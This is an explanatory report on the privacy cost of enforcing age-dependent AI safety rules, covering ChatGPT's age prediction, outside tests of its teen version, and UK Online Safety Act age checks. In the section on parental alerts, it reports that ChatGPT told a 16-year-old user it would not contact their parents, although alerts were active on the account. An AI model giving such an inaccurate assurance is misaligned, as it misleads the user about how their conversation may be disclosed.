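# The surveillance cost of making AI safety rules enforceable

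## Why a rule about users needs data about users

Some safety rules for AI systems apply to every user, and others depend on the user. A chatbot provider may allow romantic role play for adults but not minors, release exploit code (software that takes advantage of a security flaw) only to security professionals, or alert the police when a user seems to be planning violence. The provider needs information about its users to follow such rules. That information can leak or be used for something else, and people who would rather not share it may stay away. Governments are now writing rules that depend on the user into law, mostly to protect children.

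Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play the user's boyfriend on the evening after a first date. A provider may allow this for a 30-year-old, but it must refuse a 14-year-old if it bars romantic role play with minors, as ChatGPT does for users it takes to be under 18. Both can type the same words, so the request alone doesn't reveal the user's age. A mention of homework might come from a teacher, and a mention of a mortgage might be invented. If the chatbot asks for an age, the user can easily lie. The answer can matter a great deal to some families. Megan Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She asked for "proper age verification" in place of an app-store label, according to Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*.

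One rule is that a model must never produce sexual images of children. A reviewer can check it by looking at the image, whoever asked for it. The role-play rule, by contrast, is a *user-dependent rule*, which means that how it applies depends on a fact about the user. That fact may be an age, an identity or profession, or an intention or state of mind, and what a provider has to know differs considerably among them.

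Age is the simplest fact about a user to verify. An official document records it, and a provider enforcing a single age limit needs only a yes or no. Profession is harder, because a security tester who asks for exploit code needs an employer or client to vouch for the work, and the justification lapses when the job ends. No document records intent. The evidence for it is in the user's conversations, often several over weeks, and intent can change overnight. Transformer reports an OpenAI figure from October 2025 that roughly 0.15% of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal plans or intent in their chats in any one week. To find them, a provider has to run at least an automated check on every user's conversations.

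The same holds for age, because a provider cannot identify minors without also checking adults. France's Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel) drew this conclusion in *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026), when it struck down a ban on social networks for children under 15 on 14 August 2026. The judges objected mainly to the ban's breadth, since it covered services with no established risk and gave parents no way to lift it. They also objected on privacy grounds, reasoning that such a ban by itself implies that everyone, including adults, must prove their age before entering, and that the legislature had set no conditions or limits on that proof.

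If a provider gives everyone the version meant for children, it doesn't need data about age to sort users, but adults lose access to things they may lawfully have.

### Four ways to establish an age

*Age assurance* means any method of establishing a user's age or age range. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 publications and found that they used "age verification" for document checks, algorithmic guesses, self-reported ages and plain access rules. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by the evidence they rely on, which is more useful for comparing how much surveillance they require.

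In *self-declaration*, the user states an age or birth date and nobody checks it. US law on children's data long allowed this. It restricts what services may collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent, but its "actual knowledge" standard lets a company treat users as old enough if they tick a box saying so.

*Age verification* establishes a person's age from an authoritative record. The user may photograph a passport and add a selfie to show that the holder is present, or a bank, phone company or government agency that already knows the person can confirm their age. Lueks and colleagues rate the assurance as high because its reliability comes from the official document. It does not work for people who have no such document, including many teenagers.

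*Age estimation* infers a user's age from a physical trait, usually a face in a selfie. It requires no paperwork from the user, but it is least accurate for teenagers and young adults, the people age checks mostly concern. Lueks and colleagues cite 2024 tests by the US standards institute NIST in which even the best algorithms had average errors of around three to five years for teenagers.

In *age inference*, a provider guesses a user's age from behaviour and account data, such as what the user talks about or how old the account is. OpenAI calls this age prediction, and the UK data regulator calls it profiling. It is convenient because the user may never notice it, but it requires the provider to analyse what people do on the service.

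All of these methods involve personal data. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, and its communications regulator, Ofcom, acknowledged this in a joint statement in March 2026, as Privacy Laws & Business reports in *ICO and Ofcom*. They also said that self-declaration alone does not work. The amount of data a check collects depends on its design. *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a technical assessment from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, finds that the most common systems require a name, email address, phone number or picture of the face, but that more private designs exist and are spreading.

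### Two kinds of error

An age check can mistakenly treat a minor as an adult (a *missed minor*) or an adult as a minor (a *wrongly restricted adult*). With a given estimator, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other.

An invented example shows the trade-off a provider faces when it decides how high an age estimate must be before it treats someone as an adult. A system that estimates ages from faces puts three minors, aged 14, 16 and 17, at 16, 19 and 22. It puts four adults, aged 19, 23, 26 and 40, at 17, 20, 24 and 38.

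| Estimate needed to count as an adult | Missed minors | Wrongly restricted adults |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 (aged 16 and 17) | 1 (aged 19) |
| 21 | 1 (aged 17) | 2 (aged 19 and 23) |
| 25 | 0 | 3 (aged 19, 23 and 26) |

A better estimator would reduce the errors in both columns. Without one, choosing a row means judging which mistake is worse, and the answer may differ between a romantic chatbot and a homework helper.

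A service can soften this choice by collecting more data. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*, written for pornography services, gives a worked example with a "challenge age" set above the legal limit. Anyone whose estimated age falls below the challenge age must pass an age verification check, typically with a document. With a challenge age of 25, six of the seven people above must verify their age. If the second check is sound, no minors get in and all the adults do, but three of the adults have to produce proof from an official record.

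Researchers have paid less attention to these errors than to privacy. Ma and colleagues counted 46 publications that discuss privacy and data protection, compared with 25 that discuss accuracy, error and fairness. They also found that the literature rarely identifies who is accountable for a wrongful exclusion or what the excluded person can do about it.

### What a provider has to prove

A rule is enforceable when someone outside the company can find out whether the company follows it, and can act if it does not. An inspector can check a rule about outputs by sending prompts to the model and examining the responses. If a rule depends on who the user is, the inspector has to check whether the provider sorted its users correctly. Under a rule about minors, for example, the provider has to treat a 14-year-old as a 14-year-old and later show a regulator or court that it did so. The obvious evidence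 is the information the provider used to sort its users.

In *The Age Verification Trap* (2026), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Waydell Carvalho argues that platforms can prove that someone is old enough only by collecting personal data about who that person is, and that the only way to prove that they checked "is to keep the data indefinitely". When a dispute reaches a regulator or court, the authorities ask whether minors can still get in easily and, if they can, tell the company to do more. Carvalho concludes that strong enforcement of age rules undermines data privacy.

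Regulators in at least two of the strictest jurisdictions do not require platforms to keep data from individual age checks. Ofcom tells providers that the law does not require them to record the result of any individual check, and that their written record should contain no personal data about users. The record must describe the system, including which methods they use, which supplier runs them and how they considered privacy law, and they must keep it for at least three years. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, takes a similar approach to the country's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. In *New regulatory guidance released to support social media industry*, it says it will judge platforms on their systems and processes, not on individual accounts, and does not expect them to keep personal information from individual checks.

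Australian law goes further and requires companies to delete the data. Under *Privacy Guidance on Part 4A (Social Media Minimum Age)* (2025), from the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator, a company must destroy the selfie or document it collected for an age check once it has served its purpose, including cached copies. The regulator also warns against "padding" the list of purposes to justify keeping the data longer. A platform that breaks the privacy rules also fails to take the "reasonable steps" that the age rule requires, so keeping passport scans only to prove compliance would breach both.

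An audit of the system can replace much of the records kept on each person. An auditor can send volunteers of known age through the age check and count the errors, which is better evidence of how well it works than a store of old scans. Transformer reports that rules from the New York Attorney General's office require annual audits of age verification tools, covering accuracy and data management. British services that must demonstrate compliance can consider accredited data protection certification, according to *Ofcom and ICO issue joint guidance on age assurance* (2026).

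An audit cannot settle a dispute about one user, though. An adult who appeals against a restriction, or a court hearing a claim about a particular child, wants to know what happened in that case, and an error rate of 2% would not show that. Some individual record has to survive, but it can be minimal. Ma and colleagues distinguish four steps: a user supplies *evidence*, someone *evaluates* it, the evaluation yields a *claim* such as "over 16", and the service makes a *decision* based on the claim. A provider can destroy the evidence and keep the claim, with a note of the method and date. The OAIC draws much the same line between inputs and outputs, and lets companies keep minimal outputs to explain a decision or handle a complaint before destroying those too. Carvalho's argument still has some force as a point about incentives, because a company that fears a lawsuit may want to keep the passport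 scan as well, and can do so where no law requires deletion.

The separation also works less well for some methods and rules. Age inference relies on the account history, which the platform already holds for other reasons, and the OAIC does not require a platform to destroy existing data while the original purpose continues. Separation is harder still for rules about intent, because a provider that reports a user to the police will probably need to keep the passages that prompted the report. Without them, nobody could check the judgement that the user seemed dangerous.

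Carvalho's claim about collection is better supported. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance*, from July 2026, found that some services' systems may have missed large numbers of children. Some lacked a challenge age or liveness detection, which tests whether the camera is pointed at a live person or a photograph. Fixing those gaps means more live face captures and more verification checks. Ofcom also suggests repeating checks where people share accounts or devices, though it reminds providers that data protection law limits how often they can justify doing so.

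Deleting data quickly also does not protect it from an intruder who can copy it as it arrives. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology blog Techdirt in September, described a breach at an identity-verification company that exposed 153 million scans of driver's licences. The hackers had a live feed for more than a year, and another 400,000 records appeared on the day the breach became public.

### The parts of the surveillance cost

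The *surveillance cost* of a rule is the burden placed on users by the data needed to enforce it. It has seven parts, and a design that does well on one may do badly on another.

- Collection: a user who photographs an identity card to answer a yes-or-no question about age also hands over a name and a document number.
- Retention: an age checker keeps the photograph for months in case the user appeals.
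- Linking: a bank that confirms a customer's age may learn which services the customer opens, and when, as Lueks and colleagues warn.
- Leaks: hackers obtained identity photos that users of the chat platform Discord had submitted in age appeals.
- Reuse, or *function creep* when data or systems come to serve purposes other than the one they were built for: a checker that sees someone fail one week and pass the next can add an eighteenth birthday to a profile of that person, a case raised by Alexis Hancock of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.
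- Deterrence: in a British poll from 2025, large majorities supported age checks in principle, but only 37% would show proof of age for social media and 19% for a dating app.
- Exclusion: about 2.6 million Americans have no government identity document at all.

The poll measures what people say they would do, and many may comply when the screen appears.

The risks to users' data depend on where the check takes place. Karanicolas, Mitra and Oishee (2026) point out in *Think of the Children* that checks by each website increase the number of places that collect sensitive data, while a check on the device saves users from repeating the process but concentrates the risk in central systems that attract criminals. A face scan lets people without a passport pass the check, but it requires collecting a biometric image.

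## ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI guesses which ChatGPT users are under 18 from the way they use the chatbot and puts the accounts it suspects into a restricted version. Adults restricted by mistake can remove the restrictions with a selfie or an identity document. Most users are never asked for either, although OpenAI may be analysing their accounts the whole time.

### From the first lawsuit to a teen version

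Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had influenced his death, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Safety Controls for Teen ChatGPT Users*. OpenAI has denied liability and blamed Raine's "misuse" of the product, according to Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) counted seven suits against the company over psychological harm in 2025. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) put the number at a dozen or more by October 2026, though that count covers delusions as well as self-harm and is not limited to teenagers.

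On 16 September 2025, the day of a Senate hearing on chatbot harms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. Altman (2025) argued that conversations with AI deserve the same kind of legal protection as conversations with a doctor or lawyer. He also wanted adults to have wide freedom, so ChatGPT would flirt with them if asked and help them write a story that depicts a suicide. ChatGPT would do neither for teenagers, so OpenAI had to tell them apart from adults. It would estimate ages from how people use ChatGPT and treat doubtful cases as under 18. In some cases or countries it might also ask for an ID, which Altman called "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff".

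He called the ID check a privacy compromise but did not describe the prediction itself that way, although it applies to far more people. In a companion post, *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI conceded that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age, and promised adults a way to prove theirs.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on consumer plans on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow some weeks later. On 18 August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which it now applies automatically to anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 or whom it estimates to be under 18. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised study tools, stricter limits on romantic language and emotional dependence, and alerts to parents about eating disorders in addition to the existing alerts. The Youth AI Safety Institute, the testing arm of the advocacy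 group Common Sense Media, describes the teen version in its assessment *ChatGPT for Teens* as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that switch on for known or suspected teenagers, rather than a separate app or model.

### How OpenAI sorts an account

ChatGPT first asks new users for their age, and those who give one under 18 go straight to the teen version. The prediction model is mainly meant to identify minors who claim to be adults.

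OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published with the January rollout, listed four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. This addition is considerable because a program has to process what people write to identify topics, whereas a provider can work out how long an account has existed and when it is used from its logs.

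The model combines signals because no single one establishes a user's age. OpenAI gives examples of these signals but does not publish their weights or the score at which it treats an account as a minor's. In January, it said that it defaults to "a safer experience" when it is not confident or has incomplete information. That policy should miss fewer minors but wrongly restrict more adults.

A suspected minor can keep using the account, but ChatGPT limits graphic violence, risky viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, material that promotes extreme dieting or beauty standards, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. The teenager cannot turn these limits off. OpenAI also stops showing advertisements in the account. If the teenager links the account to a parent's, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and may receive an alert in a crisis, but cannot read the conversations.

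An adult novelist misclassified as a teenager therefore loses help with violent scenes, and receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. The novelist can ignore both and keep using the teen version. To leave it, they must verify their age through Persona, an outside identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID, or both, as it may in Italy. The ID must show the holder's name, birth date and face, but users may cover the document number. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a birth date or an age estimate.

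An adult who appeals with a document replaces an unchecked birth date in OpenAI's records with a confirmed one, which is more than the yes-or-no answer that an 18-plus rule requires. The selfie route reveals less, but it may not work for the people who need it most. Adults whose habits resemble a teenager's are probably often just over 18, where age estimates from faces are weak, so some of them will still have to produce a document.

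Age prediction adds surveillance by linking and reusing data, even though an adult whom the model classifies correctly hands over no new document. Messages that someone typed to get help with a tax return or a rash become evidence about their age. The analysis also has no natural end, because predictions can change and OpenAI may move an account into the teen version after its owner has used the adult one.

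OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user verifies their age through Persona, an identity company. An adult who objects to continuous inference can therefore avoid it by making a single disclosure to Persona. But verification is not available on every account, and the help page otherwise lists only an email address for objections.

### How often the prediction is wrong

OpenAI has published no error rate for either kind of mistake. The best-known figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* (The Decoder) and *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* (Keegan) repeat the figure, but both rely on the Journal, so they do not corroborate it. The Decoder also cites the Journal's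 estimate that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week.

Twelve percent of 100 million is 12 million missed minors in a week. The real number could be well below that. "At times" may describe a bad period early in the rollout, and OpenAI has had months to improve the model since. The 12% also may not apply to all 100 million, because many of them presumably gave their real age and OpenAI does not need to predict it. If 40 million did so and the 12% applies only to the other 60 million, the system misses 7.2 million. In either case, the error rate would have to fall a long way to bring the number of missed minors below a million.

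The number of adults wrongly restricted is harder to estimate, because no error rate for them has been published or even leaked. Complaints began soon after the rollout. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teen version who thought the check required to leave it invaded their privacy. These complaints show that the error happens but are little evidence of how often.

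Even a small error rate for adults would affect many people, since adults greatly outnumber minors on the service. OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users in September 2026. Subtracting 100 million minors leaves roughly 900 million adults. The table shows results for three invented error rates for adults, assuming that the system correctly classifies 88 million minors.

| Assumed share of adults wrongly restricted | Adults affected | Adults as a share of all accounts treated as minors' |
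|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 9% |
| 5% | 45 million | 34% |
| 10% | 90 million | 51% |

At the highest of these rates, most of the people in the teen version would be adults. A higher rate also means the system collects more sensitive data, because each wrongly restricted adult has to choose between a limited product and sending Persona a selfie or ID. Ofcom also has doubts about age inference. OpenAI could publish how many accounts it moves into the teen version and how many of their owners later verify as adults. That would give a minimum count of wrongly restricted adults, since some won't appeal.

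### The adult mode that did not arrive

The 12% figure came out in reporting on ChatGPT's "adult mode", a plan to offer erotica to adults that Altman announced in October 2025. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to R-rated films, which keep out children but not adults, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI originally planned to release the mode at the start of 2026, in text only, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

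A mode that allows explicit conversations would make each failure to identify a minor more serious, because a 14-year-old misclassified as an adult could use it. OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan in January, according to The Decoder, which cites the Journal's report. Its members expected minors to find ways around the protections and worried that adults would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI told the council it would go ahead anyway.

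In early March the company postponed the launch because it wanted to work on other products first, and internal concerns and technical problems contributed to the decision. The Decoder called the delay indefinite, while Futurism understood the Journal to mean a month or so. The delay was still in effect about six months later. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column from 6 September, found that the project had no launch date and that ChatGPT's limits on erotic content remained in force.

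OpenAI presented age prediction partly as a benefit to adults, who could have more freedom once the company knew which users were children. Adults have been subject to the prediction since January, but OpenAI has not yet provided the largest of the freedoms it promised.

### Accounts that claimed to be 19

The Youth AI Safety Institute published the most detailed outside test on 7 October 2026. Its testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after, mostly from accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for minors and called on OpenAI to keep them off it until independent tests show the protections work.

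Common Sense Media, which ran the test, receives money from OpenAI and other firms whose products it evaluates, according to the Associated Press report *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026). In January 2026 it joined OpenAI in backing a Californian measure that would require companies to use age assurance (Common Sense Media, 2026). The funding gives it no obvious motive to be harsh on OpenAI, but its support for the measure gives it a stake in stronger age checks.

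To test age prediction, the institute registered several accounts to 19-year-olds and had adult testers use them as young adolescents would. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies took this into account, and one included the line "at 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing". None of the accounts moved to the teen version, and the testers never received a request to verify their age.

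OpenAI replied that it deliberately relies on several signals, not just a user's claims, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, the company told Axios, users get added content protections, though weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The institute's testers saw no extra safeguards. That does not refute OpenAI's claim, because the topics the institute lists are mostly about school and growing up and might not have triggered a content filter.

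Switching an account because of a single statement of age would restrict many adults, since a parent may paste in a child's question and an adult may write fiction in the voice of a 13-year-old. The testers, however, made the claim repeatedly and supported it with other evidence.

The result also seems unlikely given the Journal's figure. If the system misses 12% of minors and each miss is independent, it would miss all three accounts only about once in 580 attempts. The most likely explanation is that the test accounts were atypical. They were new and run by adults, and the test stopped after one week, half of OpenAI's two weeks. The test therefore doesn't show whether the system would eventually have identified them, but it does show that a child who lies at sign-up can spend at least a week in the adult version.

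If, as OpenAI's defence suggests, prediction needs up to two weeks of behaviour, a minor who opens a new account may go undetected for up to two more weeks. OpenAI said in January that it would default to a safer experience when information is incomplete, but a new account with almost no history gets only partial protection. Full teen protection for every new account would match that promise more closely, but it would put millions of new adult users in the restricted version and send many of them to Persona.

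The institute recommends that OpenAI treat anyone not verified as an adult as a minor. Fowler, who works at the institute, asks for either much faster detection or stronger checks before access. To detect minors faster, OpenAI would have to judge age from less evidence or examine conversations more closely. Stronger checks would mean collecting more selfies and documents. Neither the assessment nor Fowler's article estimates how much privacy adults would lose under these measures.

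Results were mixed on how much children gain from being sorted correctly. On accounts registered to teenagers, ChatGPT firmly refused every request testers made for sexual or romantic role play, both before and after the August launch. It was weaker at recognising when a teenager needed help. Psychiatrists had marked 201 prompts in advance as warranting a crisis resource. The share of replies to these prompts that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it, while the share that urged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. After the launch, about one in four replies offered no hotline, professional or general medical resource. OpenAI disputes this account and told Axios that its larger-scale data shows ChatGPT displaying hotlines to under-18s more often over the period.

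The comparison is of limited use for judging age prediction. It covers teen accounts before and after the launch, and the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds. Age prediction determines whether a teenager gets the teen or adult version of ChatGPT, but the comparison does not measure how differently those versions treat a teenager.

### Parental alerts that seem to depend on history

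OpenAI is supposed to alert parents with linked accounts when their teenager's conversations suggest a serious risk. To find out what triggers an alert, the institute's testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and held conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alert arrived.

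The longer tests produced four alerts. Before the launch, one account registered to a 13-year-old sent 990 prompts over several weeks. Psychiatrists had judged that more than half of these prompts warranted crisis resources. The account generated two alerts, the first three hours after the first crisis-level message and the second three days after it. After the launch, a second account sent 450 prompts and also generated two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic concerned. The institute concluded that alerts depend on accumulated history rather than on how alarming any one conversation is.

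OpenAI objected that most of the tests may have finished too early, because parent and teen accounts need to stay linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It added this requirement to a help page only after the institute had shared a draft of its findings. The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for longer than three hours, though it does not say how many. It stood by its conclusion.

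The evidence for the conclusion about history is thin. Only two accounts triggered an alert, and they differed from the others in more than their history. For instance, they were on paid plans, while the new accounts were free. History is a plausible explanation for the alerts, but the test did not isolate its effect.

If the institute is right, the alerts also reduce privacy. A program that reacts to a single message can check it and keep nothing, but one that reacts to a pattern across conversations has to store something, either the messages or a running score. The alerts then work better when more conversations are stored and linked, and a teenager who avoids leaving a record is less likely to set one off. OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' conversations unless they or a parent opt out. ChatGPT's memory, which carries details between chats, was on by default in the institute's teen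 accounts. It is unclear whether the alerts use that memory, but if they do, a parent who turns it off to protect privacy would make them less effective.

Waiting for a pattern before alerting parents may also protect teenagers. An alert tells a parent that a child has been writing about suicide or an eating disorder, so a false alarm over a short story or class assignment discloses a private conversation for no benefit. One of the institute's invented teenagers was a 14-year-old girl who lived with an abusive father, and an alert to him could have put her in danger. Fewer and later alerts reduce such disclosures, but they leave a teenager in a first crisis without help from home. OpenAI could technically alert parents sooner, since the institute found that some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a first disclosure.

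The institute wants the alerts to include the time and more detail about the conversation. This would help parents act, and it would also tell them more about what their child wrote. Teenagers would need to know that in advance. In one September test on a 16-year-old's account, ChatGPT assured the user that it would not contact the parents, even though the account was linked to a parent's and alerts were available.

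## Age checks under the UK Online Safety Act

Where Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires websites and apps to check users' ages, the checks must be "highly effective". Ofcom, the communications regulator, issues guidance on what meets that standard and can fine companies that fall short. It can also order companies to hand over figures, so it has been able to publish far more about British age checks than OpenAI has about its own method of telling teenagers from adults. OpenAI chose that method itself and has not published how often it fails.

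### What the Act requires

The first duties took effect in January 2025. They require companies that publish pornography on their own sites to check ages well enough that children cannot normally see it. On 25 July 2025, further duties began for services where people see what other users post, such as social networks. If children are likely to use such a service, and its rules allow pornography or harmful content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, the service must use highly effective age assurance to keep children from seeing that content.

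A platform whose rules ban all of that material is exempt from this requirement, although Ofcom still recommends age checks if the platform cannot remove what it bans. The Act also does not require a platform to set a minimum age or to use strong checks to enforce one. Much of what children see on social media has therefore never been behind an age check.

The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act*. By July 2026 Ofcom had opened 23 investigations into the companies behind 88 adult sites, and 73% of those sites had since added age checks or blocked British visitors. Ofcom had also fined seven companies, and the largest fine was £1.35 million.

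### Ofcom's four criteria

A highly effective check has to do well on four criteria. *Technical accuracy* is how well the method determines age in laboratory tests. *Robustness* is how well it does so in actual use, including in poor lighting and when users try to fool it. *Reliability* means that its results are reproducible and based on trustworthy evidence. *Fairness* means that it avoids or minimises bias, for example against people with darker skin. None of these definitions sets a numerical threshold.

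Ofcom's guidance rules out self-declaration of age. The method is unreliable because its only evidence is the user's word, which is weak evidence when the user wants access. It also isn't robust, since a child can get past it by entering an earlier year of birth.

The guidance names seven methods that can meet the standard for adults: matching a photo ID to a live image, estimating age from a face, checking with a bank, checking a credit card, checking with a mobile phone operator, using a digital identity service, and estimating age from an email address. The last method uses records that organisations such as banks and utility companies hold about the email address. The guidance does not approve every version of these methods, because a service can configure a good method badly.

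The four criteria don't cover privacy, so a check could meet all of them even if the provider kept every passport scan for years. Data protection law, which the ICO enforces, is supposed to prevent that.

### The challenge age

Ofcom wants services that estimate age from users' faces to set a challenge age above 18. Anyone whose estimated age is below it would be sent to a second check, much as British shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age.

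Suppose an age estimator's results follow a bell curve centred on a person's true age, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. Its estimates would be off by about two years on average.

| Challenge age | Chance that a 17-year-old passes | Chance that a 19-year-old faces a second check | Chance that a 23-year-old faces a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (no margin) | 34% | 34% | 2% |
| 21 | 5% | 79% | 21% |
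| 25 | under 0.1% | 99% | 79% |

Raising the challenge age from 18 to 21 catches most of the minors the check would otherwise miss. Raising it to 25 catches nearly all the rest, but four in five 23-year-olds then have to prove their age another way. Each increase catches fewer additional minors and requires more adults to provide extra data.

Just under two-thirds of the services that used face estimation in Ofcom's sample set a challenge age, an estimated age above 18 that users had to reach to pass without a further check. The most common was 21, in a range of 20 to 25. Most of the social media services that checked users before showing them adult content had no challenge age, nor did several dating services, so a 17-year-old whom the software estimated to be 18 could pass immediately. Ofcom has pressed these services to change, and the dating services have begun to do so.

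Much less is known about adults who fail age checks. On average, services judged 57.8% of the people who completed a check to be over 18 or above the challenge age. The rest include both children and young adults who may have passed a second check later, so the figure can't be used to calculate an error rate. Only six of the 32 services told Ofcom how many appeals they had upheld, and many offer no appeal process.

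### What changed after July 2025

For its July 2026 report, Ofcom sent legally binding information notices to 32 services (19 pornography, nine social media and four dating). It surveyed children, parents and people who watch pornography, and installed tracking software on the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each. It also bought traffic estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. The 32 services are not a representative sample, and Ofcom warns that its research cannot establish that age checks caused the changes it observed.

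The 32 services completed over 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, up from 3 million in the previous six months. The total counts checks, not people, so someone who visits three sites may be counted three times. It leaves out age inference, which runs on every account. Checks peaked in August and then declined, probably because many services store a record that a user has passed. This spares the user another face scan, but the service has to attach the record to an account or device.

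Face estimation, the quickest method, made up 68% of completed checks on the pornography services. Digital identity services, some of which let a person prove their age once and reuse the result elsewhere, made up 2%, although 12 of the 19 services offered them. One company dropped the option after a week because users abandoned the long process. The median cost to companies is about six pence per check.

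Daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third. Some of that fall is presumably children who can no longer get in, but Similarweb's traffic data doesn't separate them from adults. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, 47% of adults said they had cut down on pornography since the checks began. The fall therefore includes adults deterred from lawful use as well as children kept out. Other visitors may have hidden their location, and Similarweb could have missed them.

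The tracking study is better evidence about children. It found that 8% of the 8- to 14-year-olds visited a pornography service in a month, counting visits where the child saw only the request for proof of age. Half of those children visited only services with age checks. Most visits (87%) lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met a check and left. But 47% of the pornography services the children visited had no check. In June 2026, 64 of Britain's 100 most popular pornography services had age checks, ten blocked British visitors, and the other 26 were open to anyone.

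The share of 15- to 17-year-old internet users who visited at least one of the three largest dating apps was 12% in both May 2025, before the duties began, and December 2025. The December figure comes from only 118 teenagers, and the apps had not yet made the improvements Ofcom asked for.

### Mixed results on social media

In Ofcom's survey from November and December 2025, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds remembered seeing harmful content online in the previous four weeks, up from 70% in March and April, before the duties began. But the share who had seen or heard something inappropriate that made them upset, scared or uncomfortable fell from 29% to 24%.

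The first result is weak evidence that things got worse, because with samples of 1,396 and 1,625 children, chance alone could produce a gap of about three percentage points. A fall of five points is harder to attribute to chance. The two questions also measure different things. For the first, Ofcom showed children a list of harmful material, including bullying and hateful content, and counted a child who saw one such post the same as a child who saw fifty. Children could be seeing fewer or milder examples without the 73% figure changing.

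Ofcom's survey shows that a large rise in data collection had not yet produced a comparable fall in the harm children report. *Online Safety*, a commentary by the law firm RPC, takes Ofcom's findings to suggest that the measures will not significantly reduce harm to children online. The data don't support that conclusion, because the survey came four months after the duties started and a child's exposure also depends on whether the platform removes harmful posts and what its recommendation system promotes.

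### Inference that may miss many children

Four of the nine social media services asked for an age at sign-up and then relied on age inference, as ChatGPT does. To test their models, Ofcom compared the number of users each service reported treating as children with Ofcom's own estimate of how many children use the service. In some cases the service's number was consistently lower, and Ofcom concluded that some models may have failed to detect a significant proportion of children.

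This is an indirect test. Ofcom's estimates include people who browse without logging in, while the companies mostly counted accounts. That difference would produce a gap even if the models were perfect. Ofcom names no service and gives no numbers, so outsiders can't judge how much of the gap this difference explains. A company with a good model could settle the matter by publishing a test on users of known age. Ofcom requires companies either to show with reliable evidence that inference is highly effective, or to replace or supplement it with a method on Ofcom's list.

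Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026), the web summary of the July report, rules out inferring age from behaviour as a way to enforce any minimum age. However accurate the model is, it needs behaviour to analyse, so the child must already be using the service.

The ICO, which calls the technique profiling, reaches a similar position from data protection law. According to Ofcom's account of the ICO's guidance, a service that bars under-13s may use profiling to find those who got past a robust age gate. The service must show that the profiling is necessary, proportionate and effective, and may not use it to make up for a weak or missing age gate. On this view, a platform cannot justify analysing everyone's behaviour by citing a problem that a proper check at sign-up would have reduced.

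### How many children get round the checks

The day before Ofcom's report appeared, the British government published *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey it had commissioned from BMG Research. The company questioned 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026 and found that 39% had got round an age check at least once, while another 14% had tried and failed.

Most of that concerned self-declaration. The most common way of pretending to be older was to enter a false date of birth, and 54% of the children who had encountered a tick-box check thought it did not work. Only 45% of all the children had encountered a stronger check, such as a face scan or a request for ID. Of the children who had pretended to be older, about one in ten or fewer reported using any one way of defeating those stronger checks by posing as someone older.

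A separate Ofcom survey gives a better idea of how often the stronger checks fail. Of the 13- to 17-year-olds surveyed, 16% said they knew how to get round them and 5% said they had done so in the past year. Both surveys probably understate how many children get round age checks, because children may not admit to it, and most of those in BMG's survey answered on a device a parent had just handed them.

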